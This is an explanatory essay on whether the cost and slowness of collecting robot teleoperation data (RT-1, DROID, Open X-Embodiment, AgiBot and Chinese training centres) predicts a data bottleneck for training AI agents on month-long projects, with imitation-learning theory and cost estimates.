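# Robot teleoperation and self-driving data as precedents for training AI on long projects

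## Demonstration data and the shortage of recordings of long projects

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task over many steps. Developers want agents to carry out projects that take a person weeks. One way to teach this is to show a model how people do it, which requires behaviour data, meaning recordings that pair what an actor perceived with what it did next. Hardly any such recordings exist for projects that last weeks. Robotics and self-driving companies began with a similar shortage, and they paid people to control robots remotely, recorded people at work and logged how cars were driven. Their experience is the closest available guide to what it would cost to collect the missing recordings for agents.

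### Why the web has text but few actions

Robots have no public stock of training data comparable to the text available for language models. A language model trains by predicting what comes next in a text, so any existing passage can serve as a training example, or as several if the developer cuts it at different points. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that there are around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text.

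The web has too little behaviour data because people publish their results rather than the steps that led to them. A spreadsheet posted online doesn't show the order in which it was built, or the formulas that were discarded because they gave wrong answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a problem of coverage, as distinct from quantity or quality. A developer may own many finished financial models but no recording of anyone building one in Excel, and buying more finished models wouldn't fill that gap.

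Software projects leave the best records because programmers keep histories of their changes. Even so, *Work Agents* (2026) points out that a code repository can link a reported problem to the edits that fixed it, but the tool outputs and failed attempts appear only in a trajectory, a recording of one attempt at a task from start to finish. Ordinary desktop work leaves fewer records. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) observed that developers had no large body of computer-use recordings to train on, and quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the situation to trying to train GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980.

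Training data for long projects lacks project records, which are step-by-step recordings of the work on a project lasting weeks, including its decisions, mistakes and revisions.

### Imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the demonstrator perceived. Its simplest form is called behavioural cloning. In Potter's robot example, a person uses teleoperation to pour water from a pitcher into a glass, moving a set of controls that a pair of robot arms follows. Meanwhile, a computer saves the camera images and the state of the robot, and this recording is a demonstration.

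In training, the model receives the images and robot state from one moment and predicts the next action, for instance as a set of joint angles. The training program compares this prediction with what the arms did, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference. It repeats this across the moments of every demonstration. Afterwards the robot runs without the person. The model uses the current images to predict joint angles, the arms move, and the next image shows where they ended up.

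Patel's example of an office task, preparing a small business's taxes, fits the same scheme. The work involves finding receipts on various websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and sending it to the tax authority. Patel estimates that this would take a competent manager a week. A recorder on the manager's computer could save the screen before every click and keystroke, along with the input itself. The model would then train to predict the next input from the screen, as the robot model predicts joint angles from images. The office task is harder in one respect, because the right action on Thursday may depend on an email the manager read on Monday. The model therefore needs the history of the work as well as the current screen.

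### Compounding error

When a model imitates demonstrations, its own actions determine what it sees next. Hu, who worked on data and evaluation at the self-driving company Waymo, gives the example of an unexpected browser pop-up in *Agents are Robots Too* (2025). A person deals with it and carries on, but a model that never saw one in its demonstrations may do something odd and reach a screen that the demonstrations never showed either, where it is even more likely to make a mistake.

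Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this drift can raise the imitator's expected cost above the expert's by as much as T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the expert at a given step.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation of how an imitator's expected loss grows with the length of a task. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, its first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it is completely lost from then on, it loses the remaining T−t+1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about T²ε, or T if that is smaller. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 5 steps in a task of 100 steps and about 368 in a task of 1,000, so making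 the task ten times as long increases the loss about 75 times.

The bound applies when each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and ε is measured in the situations the expert reaches, which is where the training data come from. It is a worst case that some tasks do reach, but errors do not grow quadratically in a task where a mistake at one step has no effect on the next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

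1. Train a model on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the right action.
4. Add the labels to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done instead. With each round, the dataset gains more examples of difficult situations the learner got into and how to recover from them.

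With DAgger, the extra cost grows as uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows roughly as Tε. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The method also needs an expert on call for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

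Both requirements look hard to meet for long projects. A bad design decision discovered in the third week is harder to undo than a wrong click. The expert would also have to repeatedly pick up somebody else's half-finished project, understand it, and say what to do next.

Later theory is more favourable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. If the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with T. If the total payoff of the task also has a fixed range, the shortfall does not grow with T at all. Without further assumptions, methods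 like DAgger cannot improve on this. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. For experts who vary their choices, as people do, quadratic growth remains possible.

So error can grow as fast as T²ε on long tasks, though on some tasks it doesn't. But these newer results measure data in whole trajectories. Even if a month-long task needs no more trajectories than a short one, each takes somebody a month to record.

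*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined failures in 2,518 agent trajectories and describes single early errors compounding across the later steps that depended on them. The trajectories averaged 10 to 33 steps, depending on the benchmark, and the longest had about 200. By comparison, a working month of 167 hours would have about 10,000 steps at one action a minute.

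### The argument under examination

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, imagines a leading lab paying billions of dollars for people to record themselves solving long tasks. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, replied that the scenario underrates the shortage of such recordings, which might add a few years to several decades to the forecast. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the similar view that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, a developer would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt at using them would probably fail.

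1. To do long tasks reliably, a model needs training on records of long tasks.
2. Such records barely exist.
3. Making them is slow and costly.
4. Robotics and self-driving, which had to make their own behaviour data, show how slow and how costly.
5. Therefore agents' progress on long tasks will slow.

The slowdown in the conclusion is relative to the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which tracked the length of tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long they take people. Naive extrapolation suggested that agents would become able to complete tasks of one working month sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

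Premise 1 has some small-scale support. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) trained a model on three sets of 1,000 trajectories each, and the set with the longest trajectories, at 41 to 60 turns, gave the best results. That set also contained the most steps in total, which may explain part of the gain. Longer trajectories are not always better. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a model trained on short trajectories and then on a selected half of the long ones was more reliable than one trained on all the long ones. Training on excessively long stretches also produced agents that kept working unnecessarily. These results don't settle whether a model can learn to handle month-long projects from records of afternoon-long ones. The LessWrong essay argues by analogy that it can't, since nobody would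 expect a model trained on three-word phrases to cope with whole paragraphs.

Premise 3 rests on an unstated assumption that people have to make the records. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) treated human annotation of long tasks as too expensive and used a model instead. The project took chains of up to five related pull requests (proposed changes to a program, with the reviewers' comments) and had the model, GLM-4.6, redo the work in order. It discarded attempts that strayed too far from what the programmers had done. Training GLM-4.6 on just 239 of the resulting trajectories, which averaged 116 tool calls, raised its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tool-using tasks, by 47%. *WorkBorne* (2026) used a teacher model to generate 15,485 trajectories from real work files, and *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) built 2,852 with a fully automated system.

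The LessWrong essay had already objected to this on the grounds that models cannot yet produce good long work, so they cannot produce good examples of it. That objection has not held up for tasks of a hundred steps. It is stronger for projects that take a month, where there may be few successful attempts to keep.

Premise 4 is a claim about the history of robotics and self-driving, so that history can test it directly. It can test premise 3 in part, by showing what paid recording costs and whether companies found cheaper substitutes. It provides little evidence on premise 1. Pouring a glass of water takes seconds and a car journey rarely takes more than a few hours, so neither field has had to learn from a month-long record. It cannot test premise 2, which depends on what companies' private archives contain. As for the conclusion, the history can show whether expensive data slowed progress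 in the two fields, but agents would face a similar delay only if they had no easier way to learn.

### Two measures for comparing the cases

Data collectors report their efforts in different units, such as hours, trajectories, miles or dollars. Two formulas make these efforts easier to compare. Both are based on usable hours, meaning hours of recording that pass quality checks and go into training, because, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up being useful.

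**Cost per usable hour = (w·m + e) / y**

Here w is pay per hour, m is the number of hours worked for each hour recorded, e is the equipment cost per recorded hour, and y is the share of recorded hours that is usable. For a robot, m is above 1, because someone has to reset the scene between attempts. For an office worker with a recorder running in the background, m may be close to 1.

**Collection time in weeks = H / (n·r·y)**

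H is the number of usable hours wanted, n is the number of recording stations, and r is the number of hours each station records per week.

In a small hypothetical robot project, operators earn $20 an hour and work two hours for each hour recorded, equipment costs $10 per recorded hour, and half of the recordings are usable. A usable hour then costs (20 × 2 + 10) / 0.5 = $100. If the project needs 10,000 usable hours and has 20 stations that each record 25 hours a week, it will take 10,000 / (20 × 25 × 0.5) = 40 weeks and cost $1 million. Doubling the number of stations halves the time and doesn't change the cost per usable hour if pay and equipment prices stay the same. With the original 20 stations, raising the usable share from 50% to 80% lowers the cost per usable hour to $62.50 and the time to 25 weeks.

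The time formula needs one correction for long projects, because a month-long project takes a month to record no matter how many stations there are. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people recording their work in a given job would produce about 300 years of experience within four months. That total is right if every hour is usable, but each person could finish at most four month-long projects in that time.

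## Research datasets: RT-1, Open X-Embodiment and DROID

Between 2022 and 2024, robotics researchers assembled robot demonstrations in three ways. Google bought a fleet of robots and employed people to operate them. A large group of laboratories merged datasets they already had. Then 13 institutions built copies of one robot station and recorded new data together. Their papers give enough figures to estimate how much usable data a robot yields per month, and report how the data affected the robots' performance.

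### RT-1

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes about 130,000 demonstrations that Google recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. Each robot had a wheeled base and an arm with a two-fingered gripper, and worked in a mock-up of part of an office kitchen. For each attempt, a program picked an instruction, such as placing a water bottle upright, and a random arrangement of the scene. The operator set out the objects, stood where they could see the robot, and moved its arm with two virtual-reality controllers.

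The dataset covers 744 instructions, but most of them are similar. In 713, the robot picks up, moves or puts down an object, and these differ mainly in which object it handles and where the object goes.

The model that Google trained on these recordings, also called RT-1, has only 35 million parameters. It predicts the next movement of the robot's arm and base three times a second, using the last six camera images and the written instruction. In tests on real robots, it succeeded in 97% of attempts at instructions from the training data and 76% of attempts at new instructions that combined familiar actions and objects. Its success rate was 83% with distracting objects added and 59% against unfamiliar backgrounds, such as a different kitchen. The data alone don't explain these scores, because two earlier model designs, Gato and BC-Z, reached only 65% and 72% on the familiar instructions after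 training on the same recordings.

Most of these tasks take a few seconds. Brohan and colleagues also tried requests that needed about ten such steps in a row, using a language model to break each request into steps. The robot completed 67% of the requests. This is roughly as expected, since a robot that succeeds at each step 97% of the time would complete ten in a row about 74% of the time.

To find out what mattered in the data, the team retrained the model on reduced versions of the dataset. Some versions capped the number of demonstrations per task, and others left out the tasks with the fewest demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent.

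| Demonstrations kept | Tasks kept | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Distracting objects | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97 | 76 | 83 | 59 |
| 51% | 100% | 71 | 52 | 39 | 59 |
| 37% | 100% | 55 | 57 | 35 | 47 |
| 22% | 100% | 59 | 14 | 31 | 41 |
| 97% | 75% | 86 | 67 | 42 | 53 |

Deleting the rarest quarter of the tasks from RT-1's training data removed only 3% of the demonstrations, but average success in the three kinds of unfamiliar situation fell from 73% to 54%. Keeping every task but removing half the demonstrations lowered it to 50%. Brohan and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. This is clearly right relative to the amount of data removed, but most of the drop came from the test with distracting objects, which had only 30 tasks. Halving the data did more damage than deleting the rarest tasks on both familiar and new tasks.

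The team also added data that their own operators hadn't recorded. One source was 209,000 successful grasps by a different type of robot arm, which had learned to pick objects out of a bin by trial and error. A model trained only on those grasps never succeeded on Google's robot. Combining them with Google's own demonstrations raised success at bin picking from 22% to 39%, and success on the original tasks fell only from 92% to 90%. Another source was 518,000 simulated trajectories. After the team added them, success at handling real versions of objects that had appeared only in simulation rose from 23% to 87%.

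Google trained a second model, RT-2, using the same robot demonstrations, which had been recorded over 17 months. It started with a large model that had already learned from text and images on the web, and trained it on the demonstrations to output movements (Lee 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). A robot running RT-2 could obey an instruction to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data, because the model had learned who she was from the web.

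### Open X-Embodiment

Few laboratories could afford 13 robots for 17 months, but many had smaller datasets from earlier projects. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, gathered 60 of these from 34 laboratories. Together they hold more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. ("Embodiment" is the field's word for the kind of body a robot has.)

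The group converted all 60 datasets to one file format. That makes them easy to load, but a model also needs inputs and outputs of the same shape from every robot. For their experiments, O'Neill and colleagues did the following:

1. They chose one camera view from each dataset and resized its images to a common resolution.
2. They rewrote each action as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it is open.
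3. They rescaled the numbers within each dataset and divided each range into 256 steps, so that the model could predict an action by choosing a step for each number.
4. When the model controlled a particular robot, software reversed the rescaling for that robot.

The seven numbers can represent a target position, a change in position or a speed, depending on how the original laboratory controlled its robot. The laboratories also measured positions from different reference points, so the same seven numbers can move one robot's gripper forwards and another's sideways. The model has to infer from the images and the instruction which kind of robot it is controlling.

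The group trained its models on data from 9 of the 22 robot types, which was all it had at the time, and tested them in 3,600 trials on six robots. Laboratories with little data of their own could gain a lot from other laboratories' data. On four of five small datasets, RT-1-X, the small RT-1 model trained on the pooled data, beat the model the dataset's creators had developed. Its average success rate across the five was 50% higher in relative terms.

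Laboratories with large datasets had less to gain. The next table compares models on two of these datasets, again in percent. One is Bridge, which was recorded with WidowX arms, and the group ran the Bridge test at two universities. RT-2-X is RT-2 trained on the pooled data, with 55 billion parameters.

| Test | Creators' own method | RT-1, that dataset only | RT-1-X, pooled | RT-2-X, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
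| Bridge, at Stanford | 13 | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| Bridge, at Berkeley | 13 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google's RT-1 tasks | – | 92 | 73 | 91 |

On Google's tasks, adding other labs' data to the small model's training lowered its success rate by 19 percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that a model with 35 million parameters was too small to learn from so many different robots at once. The much larger RT-2-X did not show the same drop, which supports this explanation. But even RT-2-X only matched the small model trained on Google's data alone, so the pooled data brought no improvement on tasks Google had already recorded in bulk.

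Adding data from other robots did teach the model new skills. The group tested Google's robot on tasks found only in the Bridge data, which was recorded on a different arm. RT-2, trained on Google's robot data, succeeded 27% of the time, while RT-2-X, trained on the pooled data, succeeded 76% of the time. Without Bridge in the pool, success fell to 43%, so much of the gain came from those recordings. The pooled data didn't improve performance with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. RT-2 could already draw on its web training for those. In a smaller model with 5 billion parameters, removing the web training cut success on the new skills from 44% to zero.

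### DROID

For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) agreed on the hardware before collecting data, which avoided the mismatched cameras and actions that merging existing recordings could not fix. They built 18 copies of one station across 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. Each station has a single Franka arm, a gripper, three stereo cameras and a laptop, all on a height-adjustable desk with wheels. The operator steers the arm with virtual-reality controllers, and the station runs from one power cable so it is easy to move.

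Over 12 months, 50 people recorded 76,000 successful trajectories, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. A session went like this:

1. The collector wheeled the station to a new scene, such as a kitchen counter or an office desk.
2. They positioned the two outer cameras and calibrated them with a checkerboard.
3. They entered every task they could think of for that scene into the laptop.
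4. Before each attempt, the program chose one of these tasks at random, so that collectors wouldn't drift towards the easy ones. From time to time it also asked for a change of lighting, camera position or objects.
5. The collector carried out the task and marked it as a success or failure.
6. After up to 100 trajectories, or about 20 minutes of recordings, they moved on.

Afterwards, crowd workers wrote up to three descriptions of each trajectory.

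To measure the benefit of this, Khazatsky and colleagues chose six tasks, ranging from closing a waffle maker to cooking lentils, and recorded 50 to 150 new demonstrations of each. They trained one model on these alone and co-trained others, drawing half of each training batch from the new demonstrations and half from a large shared dataset. Co-training with DROID beat the next best method by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions, and by 17 points when they added distracting objects or swapped the object the robot had to handle.

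Co-training with Open X-Embodiment did worse than co-training with DROID, but all six tests ran on the DROID station, so the result doesn't prove that DROID's recordings were better in general. DROID's data matched the test robot's arm and cameras exactly, unlike most of the Open X-Embodiment data. Each method also had only ten attempts per task in each condition. Still, an average gain of 22 points over six tasks is large, and a laboratory that built the same station would see that gain.

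DROID also gives cleaner evidence than RT-1 on the effect of variety. Khazatsky and colleagues compared two samples of 7,362 trajectories each, one from just 20 scenes and the other drawn at random from the whole dataset. Co-training with the random sample worked better in altered conditions, and quantity could not explain the difference.

### Hours per robot per month

DROID used 18 robot stations for 12 months, or 216 robot-months, and produced 350 hours of data. That is 1.6 hours per robot per month, or about 22 minutes a week. In the previous section's hypothetical project, each station recorded 25 hours a week, half of them usable. Those 12.5 usable hours are more than 30 times DROID's weekly output per robot.

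RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations work out to about 590 per robot per month, or 28 per working day. If they averaged 17 seconds, as DROID's did, each robot would have produced 2.7 hours of data per month. Google's robots stayed in their mock kitchens, which may help explain why they each collected more data per month than DROID's.

Discarded attempts account for only a small part of this. Collectors marked about 16,000 (17%) of DROID's 92,000 attempts as failures. If every attempt had succeeded, the yield would have risen from 1.6 hours to about 2.

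Setting up took more of the time. At 20 minutes of recording per session, 350 hours means about 1,050 sessions, each with its own move, camera placement and calibration. Within a session, a demonstration lasted 17 seconds, and somebody had to put the objects back before the next one. Both the setup and the resets raise m in the cost formula.

But set-up cannot account for most of the missing time either. If each session took half a working day, 1,050 sessions would have occupied each of the 18 stations for about 29 days in the year. The stations must have been idle for most of the year, and some may have joined late. The 50 collectors worked at research institutions and averaged 7 hours of usable recordings each, so collecting was probably not their main job. DROID's 1.6 hours per station per month therefore shows how slowly a volunteer-style collaboration gathers data, and a company with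 full-time operators should gather it much faster.

A successful attempt can also be a poor demonstration. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* that novices often finish the task with jerky movements, repeated corrections or the arm close to its joint limits. Teams tend to find these recordings only when they clean up the dataset, after paying for the operator's time. The researchers built a program that gives feedback on each attempt as soon as it ends. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved faster than the others, though one person is very weak evidence.

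### Cheaper stations and more hours

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released ABC-130K, an open dataset with ten times as many hours of recordings as DROID. It has 3,553 hours from 134,806 trajectories of 195 tasks. (The dataset's page from XDOF, one of the organisations behind it, gives 3,591 hours and 130,703 trajectories.) The average trajectory lasts about 95 seconds, against 17 in DROID, and the tasks are harder, such as folding clothes, tying shoelaces and taking credit cards out of a wallet.

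Each station has two arms and costs $8,000. Allshire and colleagues compare this with about $20,000 for ALOHA, an earlier two-armed system popular with researchers, and $30,000 for the robot used to collect AgiBot World, a Chinese dataset of about 3,000 hours.

A cheap station makes little difference if it is rarely used. At DROID's pace, an $8,000 station would record about 19 hours in its first year, so the equipment alone would cost more than $400 per hour of data. If the station recorded 25 hours a week for 48 weeks, the equipment would cost less than $7 per hour of data, and operators' pay would become the main expense.

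The low price came with a narrower range of settings. The arms sit on a table with white walls on three sides, so the backgrounds hardly vary. Allshire and colleagues chose this setup to study fine handling separately from adapting to new surroundings, and they found that many of the resulting models still worked outside the enclosure.

Allshire and colleagues tested how the amount of data affected performance on four fiddly tasks: removing credit cards from a wallet, sorting LEGO bricks, putting a pen into its cap and unscrewing a bottle. For each task they trained three models: one from scratch, one first trained on the 3,500 hours of public data, and one first trained on an internal collection of 7,000 hours. More hours gave better results on all four tasks. This is encouraging for anyone planning to buy data, but three amounts of data are too few to fit a data scaling law, a formula that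 predicts a model's error from the amount of training data. The internal data may also have differed from the public data in more than size. Allshire and colleagues list the relation between data and performance as an open question.

The robots were still unreliable with 7,000 hours of data. The group compared model designs trained on the internal collection and chose two to continue with. These two cleared all the plastic bottles into a bin in 67% and 74% of trials, fully loaded the dish rack in 30% and 23%, and turned a whole set of mugs the right way up in 1% and 2%.

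With only the general data, the robot never succeeded at folding a cardboard box. The group recorded another 10 hours of box folding under a strict procedure, which raised success to 24%. They then switched to a form of DAgger, in which an operator watched the robot and took over when it struggled. Each round added only 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings, and the operator was in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second. Allshire and colleagues call these corrections crucial to good performance on the task. This suggests that an hour of corrections aimed at a known weakness can improve performance as much as many hours of general demonstrations.

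They also studied differences between operators, using T-shirt folding. Operators improve with practice, so the group first dropped the earlier half of each person's recordings. A model trained on everyone's remaining recordings completed 4 folds out of 10. A model trained only on the most prolific operator, whose work was quick and neat, completed 2 out of 10, because that left just 19.5 hours of recordings. The best approach was to keep everyone's recordings and label them by operator, which produced a model that completed 8 out of 10 when prompted for the neat operator's style. With ten trials per condition these numbers are rough, but they suggest that mediocre recordings are worth keeping if they are labeled by operator.

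### Crowdsourcing by smartphone

The other way to cut costs is to do without the station. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) let people control a simulated robot over the internet by moving a smartphone, which tracks its own position and passes the motion on to the gripper. In five days, more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries recorded 6,746 demonstrations. Including demonstrations from an earlier user study, the dataset contains 7,510 demonstrations totaling 50.6 hours. The crowd produced almost 9 hours of data a day, while DROID's 18 stations together averaged about one.

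Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 1,000 demonstrations cost $1.92, but this covers only cloud computing, with four people sharing a graphics processor. Their estimate assumes 120 demonstrations per person per hour, so 1,000 would take more than eight hours of one person's time. At $10 an hour, labor would add about $83.

The recordings also needed heavy filtering. In the user study, people restarted 29% of attempts with a smartphone and 42% with a virtual-reality headset, though a short training course lowered these rates. The team trained its models on only the half of the crowd's demonstrations in which the gripper travelled the shortest distance.

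The models did well on short tasks. The best reached 100% success at lifting an object, where demonstrations averaged under 6 seconds, but only 12% at a kitchen task with demonstrations averaging 48 seconds. On a real robot, a model trained on 98 expert demonstrations, given with the same phone controls, lifted the object in 13 of 25 attempts. A crowd can practise only tasks that someone has simulated, and Agarwal and colleagues expect building varied simulated environments to become the next bottleneck.

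### What pooling solved

Pooling data gave researchers more variety than any single laboratory had. Khazatsky and colleagues counted 2 scenes in RT-1's data, 311 in Open X-Embodiment's and 564 in DROID's. Pooling also spread the cost of collecting data. DROID's 13 institutions contributed an average of about 27 hours of recordings each, and each received all 350 hours, while the members of Open X-Embodiment shared recordings they had already paid for.

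Robot actions remained incompatible across laboratories that had chosen their robots separately. DROID solved this for its own members, but only by standardizing their hardware in advance, and its single-arm recordings still don't match the newer two-armed stations. Allshire and colleagues consider Open X-Embodiment hard to use because its quality varies widely and its labels are unreliable. They describe DROID's tasks as mostly single-step pick-and-place.

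Sharing also did little to increase the total amount of robot data, which is still tiny compared with the text available to language models. ABC-130K's 3,553 hours equal about 21 months of one person's work at 167 hours a month, so the same recording time would yield about 21 trajectories of month-long projects.

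## Commercial teleoperation: Physical Intelligence and the Chinese training centres

Companies now pay people to operate robots full time, and they collect far more data than the research groups did. One centre in Beijing has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of recordings, more than eight times what ABC-130K contains. The American company Physical Intelligence has trained models on thousands of hours of recordings, and later tens of thousands. For its more recent models, it has replaced some of the new demonstrations with the robots' own attempts and recordings from other sources, though people still do a lot of the work.

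### A shift at a training centre

*AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes a 4,000-square-metre site where operators used about 100 identical humanoid robots to record the AgiBot World dataset. The site has mock homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices, stocked with more than 3,000 objects. Each robot has two arms, a wheeled base and eight cameras. Operators control it with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, or with a motion-capture system that transfers their body and finger movements to the robot.

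Before a task enters the schedule, staff try it out to check that the robot can do it, and they write a standard that every demonstration has to meet. A shift then repeats the same cycle:

1. The operator sets out the objects for the task.
2. They carry out the task through the robot, while a computer saves the camera images and joint positions 30 times a second.
3. If they drop something but can recover, they carry on and finish.
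4. Software checks the recording for missing frames and uploads it. Meanwhile, the operator puts the objects back for the next attempt.
5. A reviewer compares the recording with the written standard and discards it if it falls short.
6. Annotators describe the task and each of its steps in words. If the operator made a mistake and recovered, they also mark when it happened and why.

One American operator can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

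The AgiBot team also trained models on small batches of recordings to find problems early. One model paused for a long time before it started to move. The annotators had already noticed a lot of idle time in the recordings, so the team changed the operators' instructions and cut the idle frames. Models can pick up bad habits like this even from complete recordings of successful attempts.

Recordings of a mistake and a recovery make up about 1% of the dataset. That is very little, given that compounding error comes from situations missing from the demonstrations.

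### How much the centres produce

AgiBot World contains 2,976 hours of recordings in about a million trajectories, an average of about 10.7 seconds each. However, *AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that most last 30 to 60 seconds. The count may include short segments of longer recordings, so the total hours are the safer figure for comparing costs.

In the team's tests, models first trained on AgiBot World did 30% better on average than those first trained on Open X-Embodiment. A sample of AgiBot World with a tenth as many hours as Open X-Embodiment still gave an 18% advantage. Part of the advantage may come from matching hardware, as with DROID.

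The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics has a larger site, with more than 150 robots in nearly 6,000 square metres. By September 2026 it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside partners, and it said that over 95% of its data passed quality checks, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*. The delivered data comes to about 200 hours per robot. A DROID station, at 1.6 hours a month, would need more than ten years to record as much, so full-time operation makes a large difference, as expected.

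A smaller centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers, whose average age is just over 20. They produce more than 20,000 usable "pieces" of data a day, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is about 500 per trainer, or one a minute over an eight-hour shift. A piece is probably much shorter or simpler than one of the demonstrations Google's operators recorded for RT-1, since they recorded only about 28 per robot per day.

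China had more than 70 such training grounds in operation by the end of June 2026, and another 46 planned or under construction. Zhang also cites an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that useful general-purpose robots will need at least 10 million hours of data, more than 300 times what the Beijing centre has delivered. GF Securities puts the worldwide total at less than 5% of the hours needed, but another industry estimate gives China alone about 500,000 hours, which would already be 5%. Neither estimate comes with a method, so both are rough guides at best.

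Some data collection is also moving out of mock rooms. AGIBOT, which makes the robots used for AgiBot World, is releasing a new dataset in five phases. It recorded most of the first phase's several hundred hours in commercial and service settings.

### The cost of a usable hour

Reliable figures for pay and equipment are scarce. Live in the Future's *It Costs $26.5 Million a Year to Train a Humanoid Robot's Brain* (2026), a blog post, found American job advertisements for robot operators at $22 to $35 an hour. Its figure for Shanghai, $6 an hour, is a guess based on what machine operators earn there. It estimates the annual wage bill at AgiBot's site at $5.3 million, but this assumes that all 200 operators work 17 hours a day. If they instead split those hours into two shifts, the bill is about half that.

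The table applies the cost formula to the Beijing centre. Only the usable share comes from the centre itself.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, w | $6 | Assumed, from the guess for Shanghai |
| Hours worked per recorded hour, m | 6 | Assumed, including checking and labelling |
| Price of a robot | $30,000 | Assumed to match AgiBot's robot, as priced by Allshire and colleagues |
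| Hours a robot records before replacement | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Equipment cost per recorded hour, e | $30 | Calculated from the two assumptions above |
| Usable share, y | 0.95 | Reported by the centre |

The value of m is based mostly on Wuhan. If a trainer there records 500 pieces in eight hours, and each lasts 10.7 seconds, the average length of an AgiBot trajectory, the trainer works about 5.4 hours for every hour recorded. The remaining 0.6 hours in m is an allowance for reviewers and annotators.

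A usable hour then costs (6 × 6 + 30) / 0.95 ≈ $69, and the centre's 30,000 hours would have cost about $2.1 million. At American pay of $30 an hour, a usable hour would cost $221. Equipment could matter as much as pay, since a usable hour at Chinese wages would cost $196 if each robot recorded only 200 hours before it needed replacing. The centre's usable share depends on its own standard. If a customer could train on only half of the recordings, a usable hour would cost $132. None of these figures includes rent, engineers or profit.

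At $69 an hour, GF Securities' 10 million hours would cost about $690 million, or $2.2 billion at American pay. The time needed depends on how many robots work in parallel. At 5.4 hours of work per recorded hour, each robot would record for 7.4 hours in a 40-hour week. If all 116 Chinese centres, open or planned, had 150 robots each and 95% of the recordings were usable, they would need about 82 weeks. These assumptions about the centres are very optimistic, but the calculation shows that a shortage of this kind can shrink quickly once many sites record at the same time.

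### π0 and π0.5: using data from other robots

Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and learning a new task took another 1 to 20 hours of demonstrations, according to Live in the Future. At the American rate above, 10,000 hours would cost about $2.2 million.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the next model, which was meant to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The team had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources. Some came from robots in laboratories, and some from arms that the team fixed to tables and counters in people's homes. These arms were lighter and easier to transport than the wheeled robots, so the team could take them to a wider range of homes. The rest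 included captioned images and questions about pictures from the web.

Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes down the next small step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then predicts the movements for that step. It can therefore learn the two stages from different data. To improve its choice of steps, expert users told a robot what to do one step at a time while the model controlled the arms. These sessions recorded good decisions about the order of work without anyone teleoperating the robot.

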